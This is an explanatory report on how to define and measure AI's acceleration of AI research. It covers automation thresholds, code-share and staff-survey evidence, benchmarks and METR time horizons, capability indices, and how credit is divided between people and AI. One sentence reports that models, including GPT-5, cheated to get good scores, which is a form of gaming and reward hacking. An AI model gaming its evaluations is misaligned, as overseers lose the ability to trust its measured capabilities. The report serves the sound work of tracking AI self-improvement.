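Because effective compute grows exponentially, tripling the pace cubes the annual growth factor rather than tripling it. Suppose effective compute grew tenfold a year in the baseline period, or a millionfold over six years. To fit the same growth into two years, it would have to grow 1,000-fold a year.

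No single benchmark can compare models that are so far apart, so the definition relies on an imaginary panel of experts who judge the models' relative economic value. Even with this definition, METR saw signs that some participants had understood the concepts differently. The specialists generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* also uses a threefold threshold, but for software progress alone. If the training compute needed for a given result used to halve every 12 months, the threshold is AI that could make it halve every four months. If we assume for simplicity that algorithms and training compute each supply half of the growth in capability, tripling software progress only doubles the overall pace (½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2). Software would have to improve five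 times as fast to triple the overall pace, as in METR's survey, so two people who both say "three times" could mean very different events.

The pace can also rise because a company bought more chips or hired more people, so some definitions add a condition about the cause. Anthropic's policy threshold, for example, requires that AI plausibly explain a doubling. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, with about 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that these estimates imply an AI-driven pace of 1.7 times the old one, so Anthropic would meet a threshold of two only if the definition counted acceleration from all causes.

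### Acceleration that sustains itself

The last threshold is self-sustaining acceleration, which needs no growth in staff or chips. Eth and Davidson call this a "software intelligence explosion" when hardware is held fixed. The AI Futures Project looks for a feedback loop in which "each successive doubling of AI capabilities takes less time than the last". If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 70 percent as long as the one before, the next two take 8.4 and 5.9 months. If each instead takes 20 percent longer than the one before, they take 14.4 and 17.3 months, and progress is slowing even if AI does all the research.

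Observers need at least two doublings to see any trend, and more to be confident of it, so they can confirm this threshold only after it has been crossed. Companies also keep buying chips, and Eth and Davidson acknowledge that hardware probably won't stay constant, so analysts would have to estimate how fast progress would have been without the new chips.

### One laboratory on one day

In a hypothetical laboratory, AI writes 80 percent of the code. The technical staff and the AI together make 2.0 units of progress a month. The staff alone would make 1.0, the same as before AI began to help. The AI alone would make 0.1, and could keep up that pace indefinitely.

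| Threshold | What the figures show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the work | AI writes 80 percent of the code, but nobody has counted tasks | Passes for code, unknown for tasks |
| Adequacy | Progress without people is 0.1, which is above zero | Passes |
| Parity | Losing the AI costs 1.0, losing the people costs 1.9 | Fails |
| Cotra's "full automation" | Dismissing the staff slows progress by 95 percent | Fails |
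| Supremacy | Progress without people would have to exceed 2.0 | Fails |
| Superhuman coder | Nobody has measured the AI's speed and cost against the best coder's | Unknown |
| SAR, 2026 wording | AI alone makes 0.1, and the existing staff alone make 1.0 | Fails |
| ASARA | AI in every job makes a tenth of the progress that people do | Fails |
| AI builds its successor unaided | AI alone makes progress at a twentieth of the usual pace | Passes if there is no time limit |
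| Twice the earlier pace | 2.0 compared with 1.0 | Passes |
| Three times the earlier pace | 2.0 compared with 1.0 | Fails |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | One month's figures cannot show a trend | Unknown |

A press officer could correctly announce that AI writes most of a laboratory's code, has doubled the pace of research and can improve itself without people. A sceptic could reply, also correctly, that the laboratory would lose 95 percent of its progress if its staff left.

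The table also shows why it is hard to say how much of the progress is "due to AI". Removing the AI cuts progress by half, which suggests 50 percent, but the AI alone makes only 0.1 out of 2.0, which suggests 5 percent. The same two methods put the people's contribution at 95 percent and 50 percent. As Cotra notes, the losses from removing each side need not add up to 100 percent, because people and machines make each other more productive.

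The definition based on an AI building its successor gives the strangest result, because most people associate this idea with an intelligence explosion. If this laboratory normally takes six months to build a new model, the model represents 12 units of progress, and the AI alone would need 120 months to build it. The model would be long out of date by then, but the AI would still meet the definition because it had built the model unaided. The definition should therefore include a time limit.

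The "earlier pace" results depend on the assumption that the laboratory made 1.0 a month before AI helped. In a real laboratory, today's pace without AI would probably differ from that figure. If the easy ideas have run out, today's staff might make only 0.7 without AI. AI would then be multiplying progress by almost three, even though the pace had only doubled since the earlier period.

If the AI improved and the other two figures stayed the same, the laboratory would pass parity when progress without people rose above 1.0, "full automation" when it passed 1.5, and supremacy when it passed 2.0. Parity could come years before supremacy.

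### A checklist for a usable definition

A definition of any of these kinds is easier to test if its author answers five questions in advance.

1. What is the baseline period? METR's survey used 2018 to 2024. A baseline of "last year" is a poor choice because it moves. A laboratory whose pace rises by 40 percent every year never doubles its pace of the year before, although after four years it is working almost four times as fast.

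2. What is the measure? Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so the figure may not apply to messier work. The definition should name the index and the method of analysis before anyone sees the results.

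3. How long must the change last? One unusually good model can double a month's progress. A two-year window, as in METR's survey, guards against this, but a regulator who waited two years for confirmation might be too late to do anything. A shorter window, such as six months, would give more false alarms and more time to act.

4. Whose systems count? Lorica notes that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. One company may have crossed a threshold that the field as a whole has not. The definition should also state whether unreleased models count, since a company may use them in its own research for months before the public sees them.

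5. Who judges, and what can they see? Staff know most about their own work, but METR considered Anthropic's staff survey weak evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample and the wording, and noted that people find it hard to give accurate answers to such questions. Outside judges depend on what the company shows them and lets them publish. METR was free to share its main conclusions about Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Salvaggio adds that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors, and that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public.

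A definition should also say whose judgement prevails if a company and outside judges disagree, since they can reach different conclusions from similar evidence. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

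The checklist might turn Cotra's 25 percent threshold into a test like this. For six months, the leading company gives equal numbers of chips to two groups that cannot see each other's work. One group has people and the company's best AI, including unreleased models, and the other has only the same AI and a written goal. The mixed group's progress is the baseline. If the mixed group halves the training compute needed to reach a fixed score, the AI-only group must cut that compute by a factor of about 1.7, which is three-quarters as much progress on a logarithmic scale. Outside examiners with full access to both groups' records decide whether it has. The trial would be expensive, because if the AI were only just adequate, half of the chips would produce almost nothing for six months.

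## Measuring how much of the research AI does

Until a company has AI do research without people and compares the results, estimates of how much of the research AI does have to rely on weaker evidence. Companies publish a lot about code, because their computers already record who or what wrote each line. But coding is only part of research, and the number of lines is a crude measure of coding.

### AI's share of the code

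Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic counts the lines entering its production code that it can trace to Claude. It considers this conservative, because some of Claude's lines are missing from its records and because the remaining lines include files that other software generated. The company's leaders have estimated Claude's share at 90 percent or more, but they include scripts and experimental code.

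The rise in Claude's share of the code is good evidence that Anthropic's engineers changed how they work in little more than a year. But it is poor evidence about who does the thinking, because a line counts the same whether an engineer told Claude exactly what to write or Claude worked out the method itself. The share also has little room left to rise. It might grow only from 85 to 95 percent even if Claude went from following instructions to planning whole projects.

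### What eight times the code implies

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere in the same publication, it gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. That baseline is a little higher, because output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and then began to climb. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

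Some of the extra code does work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have spent that time, so the fixes, though useful, didn't save it four years of an engineer's work.

Amdahl's law gives a simple way to go from faster coding to faster research. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

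1 / (1 − *f*)

If that fraction becomes *s* times as fast instead, the whole speeds up by 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up (*f*) | Whole job, if that share becomes instantaneous | Whole job, if that share becomes ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times as fast | 1.8 times as fast |
| 80 percent | 5 times as fast | 3.6 times as fast |
| 90 percent | 10 times as fast | 5.3 times as fast |

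Anthropic's 80 percent is a share of lines, whereas *f* is a share of the time that the work took before AI, so it would be wrong to put the 80 percent into this formula and conclude that there is a fivefold speed-up. For coding, *f* might be only 50 percent, which would limit the speed-up to twofold.

Kwa nevertheless argues that the uplift at Anthropic is probably more than two, because a strict bottleneck is hard to reconcile with eight times the code. If every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, a researcher with instantaneous coding could finish twice as many projects and would need only twice as much code. So Anthropic's researchers must be writing code that is worth less than it used to be, or using code in place of other work, for example by running ten versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

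Kwa's simplest model gives code and other work equal weight:

research output = √(code × other work)

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The answer hardly changes when he varies how easily code can replace other work. Two cases from his model show why. Both start with researchers who spend half their time coding.

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who can code faster shift time to the rest of their work, and coding might fall to 17 percent of their week. To produce eight times the code in about a third of the time they used to spend on it, they must be coding 23 times as fast, and their total output rises 2.7-fold. If code is a good substitute, they spend more of the week on it, perhaps 83 percent. They then need to code only 4.8 times as fast to produce the same amount of code, and their total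 output rises 2.9-fold.

The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. Kwa gives three ways it could fail. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a 2025 METR trial, developers' finished changes were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. People may also write code that is barely useful because writing it now takes less effort, or spend more time coding because it has become more fun. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, Kwa's rough central estimate, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the simple model gives an uplift of 2.1.

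Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, thinks larger discounts are plausible. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has very little value, the eightfold increase shrinks to 2.7-fold and the uplift to about 1.6. Kwa replies that wordiness cannot explain the recent growth, because AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025. Code per person was then 2.5 times the baseline, and it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters. This reply is weaker on usefulness than on wordiness, since people may well write more unnecessary code as code gets easier to produce. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, counting only the help from coding agents. The code figures are compatible with an uplift of about 1.6 to 2.8, and it could be higher if AI also speeds up the rest of the job.

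### Asking the staff

A survey can cover all of a researcher's work. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the work people take on only because AI makes it easy.

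Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. The sample was small, and METR criticised the survey's wording. The question is also hard to answer for people who no longer write code. One Anthropic employee said it had been about five months since they last wrote any code, and someone in that position would have to guess how fast they would now be at writing it. METR's trial gives a stronger reason for doubt, because the developers in it were wrong about whether AI had sped them up at all.

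### Which tasks agents finish on their own

Companies can examine the tasks that staff give to agents instead of relying on people's impressions. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts its researchers' use of agents into six phases of research defined by Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Use grew in every phase between January and August. In January agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were also giving much more technical help and monitoring more training runs. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of their output.

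OpenAI measured that output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. This makes the finding about planning hard to interpret, because planning would be a small share of the tokens even if agents made all the plans. A decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence, while the code for the next project may take thousands of lines.

OpenAI also reported that, by mid-August, agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Agents therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the days worked (3.1 out of 4.1), but their share of the research could be higher or lower, because an agent's day may be worth much more or much less than a person's. It would be worth less, for example, if a researcher ran four agents on the same problem and kept one result.

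Success rates are a more useful measure. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents finished without human help rose between March and October 2026. It rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks in writing the code that runs finished models for users.

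These percentages could understate how much time AI saves. If a researcher spends ten minutes correcting an agent on a three-hour task, the agent has not completed the task on its own, but the researcher has still saved nearly three hours. Those ten minutes matter a great deal for the removal tests, though, because the task might have failed without them.

The percentages also cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents and whose outcome OpenAI could determine. A researcher who expects an agent to fail at a task may not assign it, which would make agents look more capable than they are. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder work, which would make the improvement look smaller than it is. An AI system judged the outcomes, and the task lengths are estimates.

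### Benchmarks of research tasks

Benchmark results are easier to compare than records of daily work because every model attempts the same tasks and the scoring is fixed in advance. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score 15 months later. Anthropic tests how much a model can speed up the code that trains a small model. The average speedup rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that real training runs have not become 52 times as fast.

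Both benchmarks start with a goal that someone else chose. In April 2026 Anthropic published a more open experiment, on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap the researchers closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 percent in about a week. A team of Claude agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computation. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the winning method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

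Anthropic has also tried to test Claude's judgement directly. It took 129 moments from research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64 percent for Mythos Preview. This comparison favoured Claude because Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researchers were wrong. At 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is evidence of improvement, but the 20 percent figure suggests that a laboratory would still have lost a lot by letting Claude make all of these decisions.

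A model can also get a good score by cheating. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR found many cases of this when it used AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.

### Why long tasks have become hard to measure

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to put such results on a scale that people can understand. It is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and METR needs both tasks that the model usually solves and tasks that it usually fails to estimate it. By early 2026, METR was running short of tasks that were hard enough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR's estimate of 12 hours for that model therefore had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

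METR also has to know how long each task takes a person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had timed people on only about a sixth of the tasks over eight hours, and it used estimates for the rest. Timing more people is expensive. An online essay, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting every task. This would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

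Consistent errors in the human times affect the horizons more than their doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 12 hours could really be 5 hours or 28. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that lengthens all the task times by the same factor also lengthens every model's horizon by the same factor. However, he could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also distort the trend.

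Even if task times were measured perfectly, equal multiples of a time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a person needs. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

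In an update on 20 November 2026, METR tried to extend its measurements by including much longer and more open-ended tasks than those in the original set. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

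The failure at designing evaluations is especially relevant because that is part of an AI researcher's job. Benchmarks are also least informative about this kind of work, because no program can check whether a new evaluation is useful. METR had to rely on its own staff's opinion, which is slower and leaves more room for disagreement.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compared time horizons, meaning the length of tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. He used capability scores to estimate the horizon METR's method would give for each model. These estimates were 33 times the horizon he derived from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the one he derived from Google's. For the most capable models on 1 September, he estimated a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes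 for real work at OpenAI.

The size of this gap is uncertain because Naam had to convert one kind of score into another, and because some tasks that staff give to agents may be impossible for anyone. But benchmark designers remove the vague instructions, missing files and changes of plan that are common in a real laboratory, so models probably do worse in the laboratory. The companies' records are therefore better evidence of how much of the research AI does, and benchmarks are mainly useful for comparing models.

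### Trials with and without AI

The most direct way to find out whether AI speeds people up is to randomly choose which tasks they may use it for. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects the developers knew well. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they would have used AI on the tasks that suited it, and nobody could have told whether those tasks went faster because of the AI or because they were easier.

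The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 percent. They had actually taken 19 percent longer than they would have without AI.

Kwa attributes this error partly to inexperience with AI, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff. The tools were also much weaker than those of late 2026, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, but the misjudgement is more relevant. The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (119 divided by 80). If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor, their fourfold uplift would really be about 2.7, which is close to Kwa's estimate from code, though there is no particular reason to expect exactly the same error.

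METR began a larger trial later in 2025. It reported in February 2026 that developers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks about 18 percent faster with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. The estimate for newly recruited developers was 4 percent faster, with a range from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and others held back tasks that they wanted to use it for.

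This problem will probably get worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes an alternative, which is to analyze the transcripts of coding agents automatically. Transcripts are plentiful, and nobody has to work without AI to produce them. But they record only work done with AI, so someone still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without it.

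A trial of this kind also measures how fast people finish tasks rather than how much they discover. If a laboratory lacks good ideas, its staff could finish every experiment in half the time and still discover little.

### What companies could record

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Companies could collect most of them without running an experiment. The metrics include the number of researchers, how a company divides its computation among uses, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. No single metric tracks automation perfectly, so Chan and colleagues recommend using several together.

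One of the easier measures to collect is capital's share of research spending, the part spent on things such as chips and computation rather than on people. This share should rise as AI takes over work from staff. OpenAI's figures suggest how quickly that could happen. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher there was using more than $600 of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth of researchers each used more than $7,000 a day. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimates how fast total use has recently been growing, and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports use of up to $23,000 a day by November.

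The capital share can also rise when AI has replaced nobody. Suppose a team spends $1 million on salaries and $1 million on computation. If it spends another $1 million on agents that do its coding, the capital share rises from 50 to 67 percent. The share would also rise to 67 percent if the team spent that money on a larger training run instead. The figures on how a company divides its computation help distinguish these cases because they show what the computation was for.

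Records of how researchers spend their time would help settle the argument about Anthropic's code. In one case from Kwa's model, researchers now spend 17 percent of their time coding, which would mean that coding has become extremely fast and other work is holding research back. In the other case they spend 83 percent, which would mean that coding has sped up less and that code has replaced much of the other work. Time records would also show which tasks people still do, and therefore which ones AI would have to take over next.

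Headcount is easy to measure, but it doesn't reliably show how much of the research AI does. A company whose researchers become more productive may hire more of them, so a growing staff doesn't prove that automation has stalled. A company might also cut staff because it has run out of money, rather than because AI has taken over their work.

Chan and colleagues recognise that companies will not want to publish everything, so they suggest that governments develop confidential reporting systems, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. OpenAI has voluntarily published more than this. The November instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the use of agents relative to the cost of human labour and how researchers divide their time.

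## Measuring a speed-up and deciding what caused it

To find out whether AI models are improving faster than they used to, researchers put models of different dates on one scale and compare how quickly the best scores rose in two periods. Even a perfect record of who did the work would not replace this comparison, because it would not measure the pace of improvement. If the pace has changed, researchers then have to work out how much of the change came from AI and how much from chips, staff or new methods.

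### Fitting a capability index

No single benchmark covers a long enough period. A test hard enough for the models of 2026 would have given nearly every model of 2023 a score close to zero, and a test that suited the models of 2023 now gives the best models nearly full marks. A capability index gets around this by combining many tests. Epoch AI's index estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time, using a formula from the statistics of school examinations:

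expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has a difficulty of 3, and *a* is 1 for both. A model with a capability of 1 should score 73 percent on the easy benchmark and 12 percent on the hard one. A model with a capability of 3 should score 95 and 50 percent, and one with a capability of 5 should score 99 and 88 percent. The second and third models are as far apart in capability as the first and second, but their scores on the easy benchmark differ by only four percentage points.

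Nobody knows the models' capabilities or the tests' difficulties beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the recorded scores. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests.

An index's zero and the size of its points are arbitrary, so points on one company's index can't be compared with points on another's. Treating equal steps on an index as equal amounts of progress is also an assumption. Stretching the top of the scale would turn a straight line into one that curves upwards. An analyst can check for this by converting points into a more natural unit, such as the extra training compute that would have produced the same gain with the old methods.

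### One jump or a faster pace

To look for a speed-up, an analyst plots the scores of the best models against their dates, fits one straight line to the earlier period and another to the later one, and divides the second slope by the first. Each period may contain only a few models, so the result is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for METR's central estimate of 1.9 at Anthropic.

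A single unusual model can look like a lasting change in pace. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model every three months, and its models' scores normally rise by one point a month. One model might gain six points more than usual before the old pace resumes, or the pace might double permanently.

| Months since the start | Old pace continues | One jump, then the old pace | Pace doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
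| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 9 | 9 | 15 | 18 |
| 12 | 12 | 18 | 24 |

After six months, both laboratories have gained 12 points, and a straight line fitted to either one's three models rises at twice the old pace. The lines differ only with later models. By month 12, the best-fit line for the laboratory with the jump rises 1.4 points a month, while the line for the laboratory whose pace really doubled still rises 2.

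The start date matters just as much. If the analysis of the jump starts at month 3 instead of month 0, the slope is exactly 1 and the acceleration disappears. An analyst who tries every start date and reports the one with the largest change will find a speed-up in almost any set of scores. It is better to choose the date for a reason unrelated to the scores, such as the month when most staff began using coding agents.

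Anthropic's results have led to this kind of dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the company's public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks the scores of its unreleased models rule this out.

### What else can change the slope

Unreleased models can improve an estimate by filling in the months between releases, which helps to distinguish a jump from a faster pace. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But unreleased models can also make an estimate worse if the analyst doesn't date all the models in the same way. Suppose a company always releases its models six months after finishing them, and progress is a steady one point a month. An analyst compares a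 public model, dated by its release, with an internal model finished six months after that release. The company finished the two models a year apart, so their scores differ by 12 points. The analyst sees a gain of 12 points in six months and wrongly concludes that the pace has doubled.

A company can also raise its scores by training on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. This makes the scores too high but hardly changes their slope, unless the company begins to tune its models more heavily. This is one reason it matters whose models an analyst includes. Bot Mutiny relays two explanations from METR for why its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Tests that no developer has seen would help, because a heavily tuned model should do worse on them than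 its index score predicts.

A jump in training compute can speed up progress without any change in the research. Suppose a company's effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, with training compute and algorithms each contributing a factor of about 3.2. If the company opens a new data centre and its training compute grows tenfold in one year, effective compute grows 32-fold, and an index that follows its logarithm rises 1.5 times as fast as usual. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic.

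A new training method can have a similar effect. The 90 percent speed-up that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models came when Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code, so the pace of progress across the field had nearly doubled before AI was doing much of the work. But a new method counts against AI as the cause only if people found it, because an AI that found the method would have caused the speed-up through it.

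Growth in a total across several companies can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. Todd uses revenue as another measure of progress in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covers. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. The same can happen with an index that tracks the best model from any company. If one laboratory gains a point a month and a rival that starts ten points behind gains two, the rival takes the lead after ten months. The best score then rises twice as fast as before, although neither laboratory has changed its pace.

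### What Google DeepMind reported

In October 2026, Google DeepMind published a detailed account of the pace of its own research in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. The chapter on loss of control states that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It adds that some parts of the research are becoming automated but people remain involved.

The first finding rests partly on an internal capability index, which had risen steadily by about 0.1 points a month. Gemini 4 Argon, the model the report covers, scored above this trend. According to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google credited the extra gain to more compute and organisational investment.

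The figures on code are very different. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) puts AI's share of the laboratory's production code at more than 75 percent. The share of code changes with about 75 percent AI involvement rose from roughly 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September. But about 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. If the 91 and 88 percent figures cover the same set of changes, at least 79 percent had both heavy AI involvement and repeated human help.

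These findings are compatible. AI can write most of the code without speeding up the whole research process if people have to keep correcting that code, or if writing code was not the bottleneck. The findings also don't rule out that AI helped. If new ideas have become harder to find, the index might have risen more slowly without AI, and a steady rise would be partly due to AI.

The claim that more compute explains Argon's score needs the same sort of evidence as the claim that AI caused it. "More compute" could mean that Google bought more chips, or that AI rewrote the training code so that the same chips did more. If the trend rises by 0.1 points a month, a model 0.3 points above it would be only three months early, and a small change in when training finished could account for much of that. We can't tell from one high score whether the next models will return to the trend.

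### What Koray Kavukcuoglu said in November

The laboratory's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview with the Financial Times on 29 November. The Arabic version, Morris (2026), is headlined *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* ("DeepMind: our AI models develop themselves"). According to Faisal (2026), *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and their faster release. AI systems now help researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and fix bugs in the next generation. He did not claim that this process runs without people, and said Google would keep human oversight.

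The October report and the interview need not contradict each other. Kavukcuoglu was describing prosaic RSI, which people at Google could be using every day while the pace of progress stays the same. Something can be a major factor in this year's AI progress, as electricity is, without making progress faster than last year's.

The release dates are weak evidence of a faster pace. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but Faisal explains that each offers a different trade-off between speed and depth. A company can release several versions of one generation close together without reaching the next generation any sooner. The News International reports that Google was planning to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and this spending could explain some of the improvement in quality.

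The pace may have changed between the two statements, since the code figures in the report end in September. But going from no significant acceleration to a large one in two months would be extraordinary for a laboratory, and Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for either. Both statements also come from a company with an interest in how people see it. A finding of rapid acceleration in a safety report could lead to demands for more safeguards, while the same claim in a newspaper makes the company look like a leader. The October report is the better evidence because it contains measurements, and the interview is a reason to ask for the next few months of the same index.

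### Why credit has no unique split

Even if everyone agreed on how much progress a laboratory had made, they could still disagree about how much of it to credit to AI. For example, a hypothetical laboratory makes 2.0 units of progress a month with people and AI together, 1.0 with people alone and 0.1 with AI alone. AI's share is 50 percent if we count what it adds to the progress people make alone, but 5 percent if we count only what it makes alone. Averaging the two gives AI 0.55 units, or 27.5 percent, and people 72.5 percent.

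The disagreement is about the 0.9 units that neither side could produce without the other (2.0 − 1.0 − 0.1). Asking how much of this is due to AI is like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. The average splits the 0.9 equally. This is an example of the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. The method treats the two sides evenly, but its answer depends on how the analyst counts them. Suppose the people consist of engineers and scientists, and neither group can make progress without the other, even with AI's help. AI can still produce 0.1 on its own. Averaging over all the orders in which the three could join now gives AI 0.4 units, or 20 percent, although the only change is that the analyst has divided the staff into two groups.

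The order does not matter in the special case where progress is the product of separate factors, because their logarithms add. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third and the company uses nine times as much compute, effective compute grows 27-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for one third of that growth and compute for two thirds, whichever comes first. But people and AI do not combine like this in the hypothetical laboratory, where either can make some progress without the other.

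The comparison should fit the question. Comparing progress with and without AI shows how far AI has sped up the laboratory, and gives a factor of two. The 0.1 is the relevant figure for whether AI could take over. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports that the answer to that question is "No", on early evidence from Epoch AI's InnovationEval test. The average would be useful for dividing a prize, but it doesn't predict what would happen if either side left.

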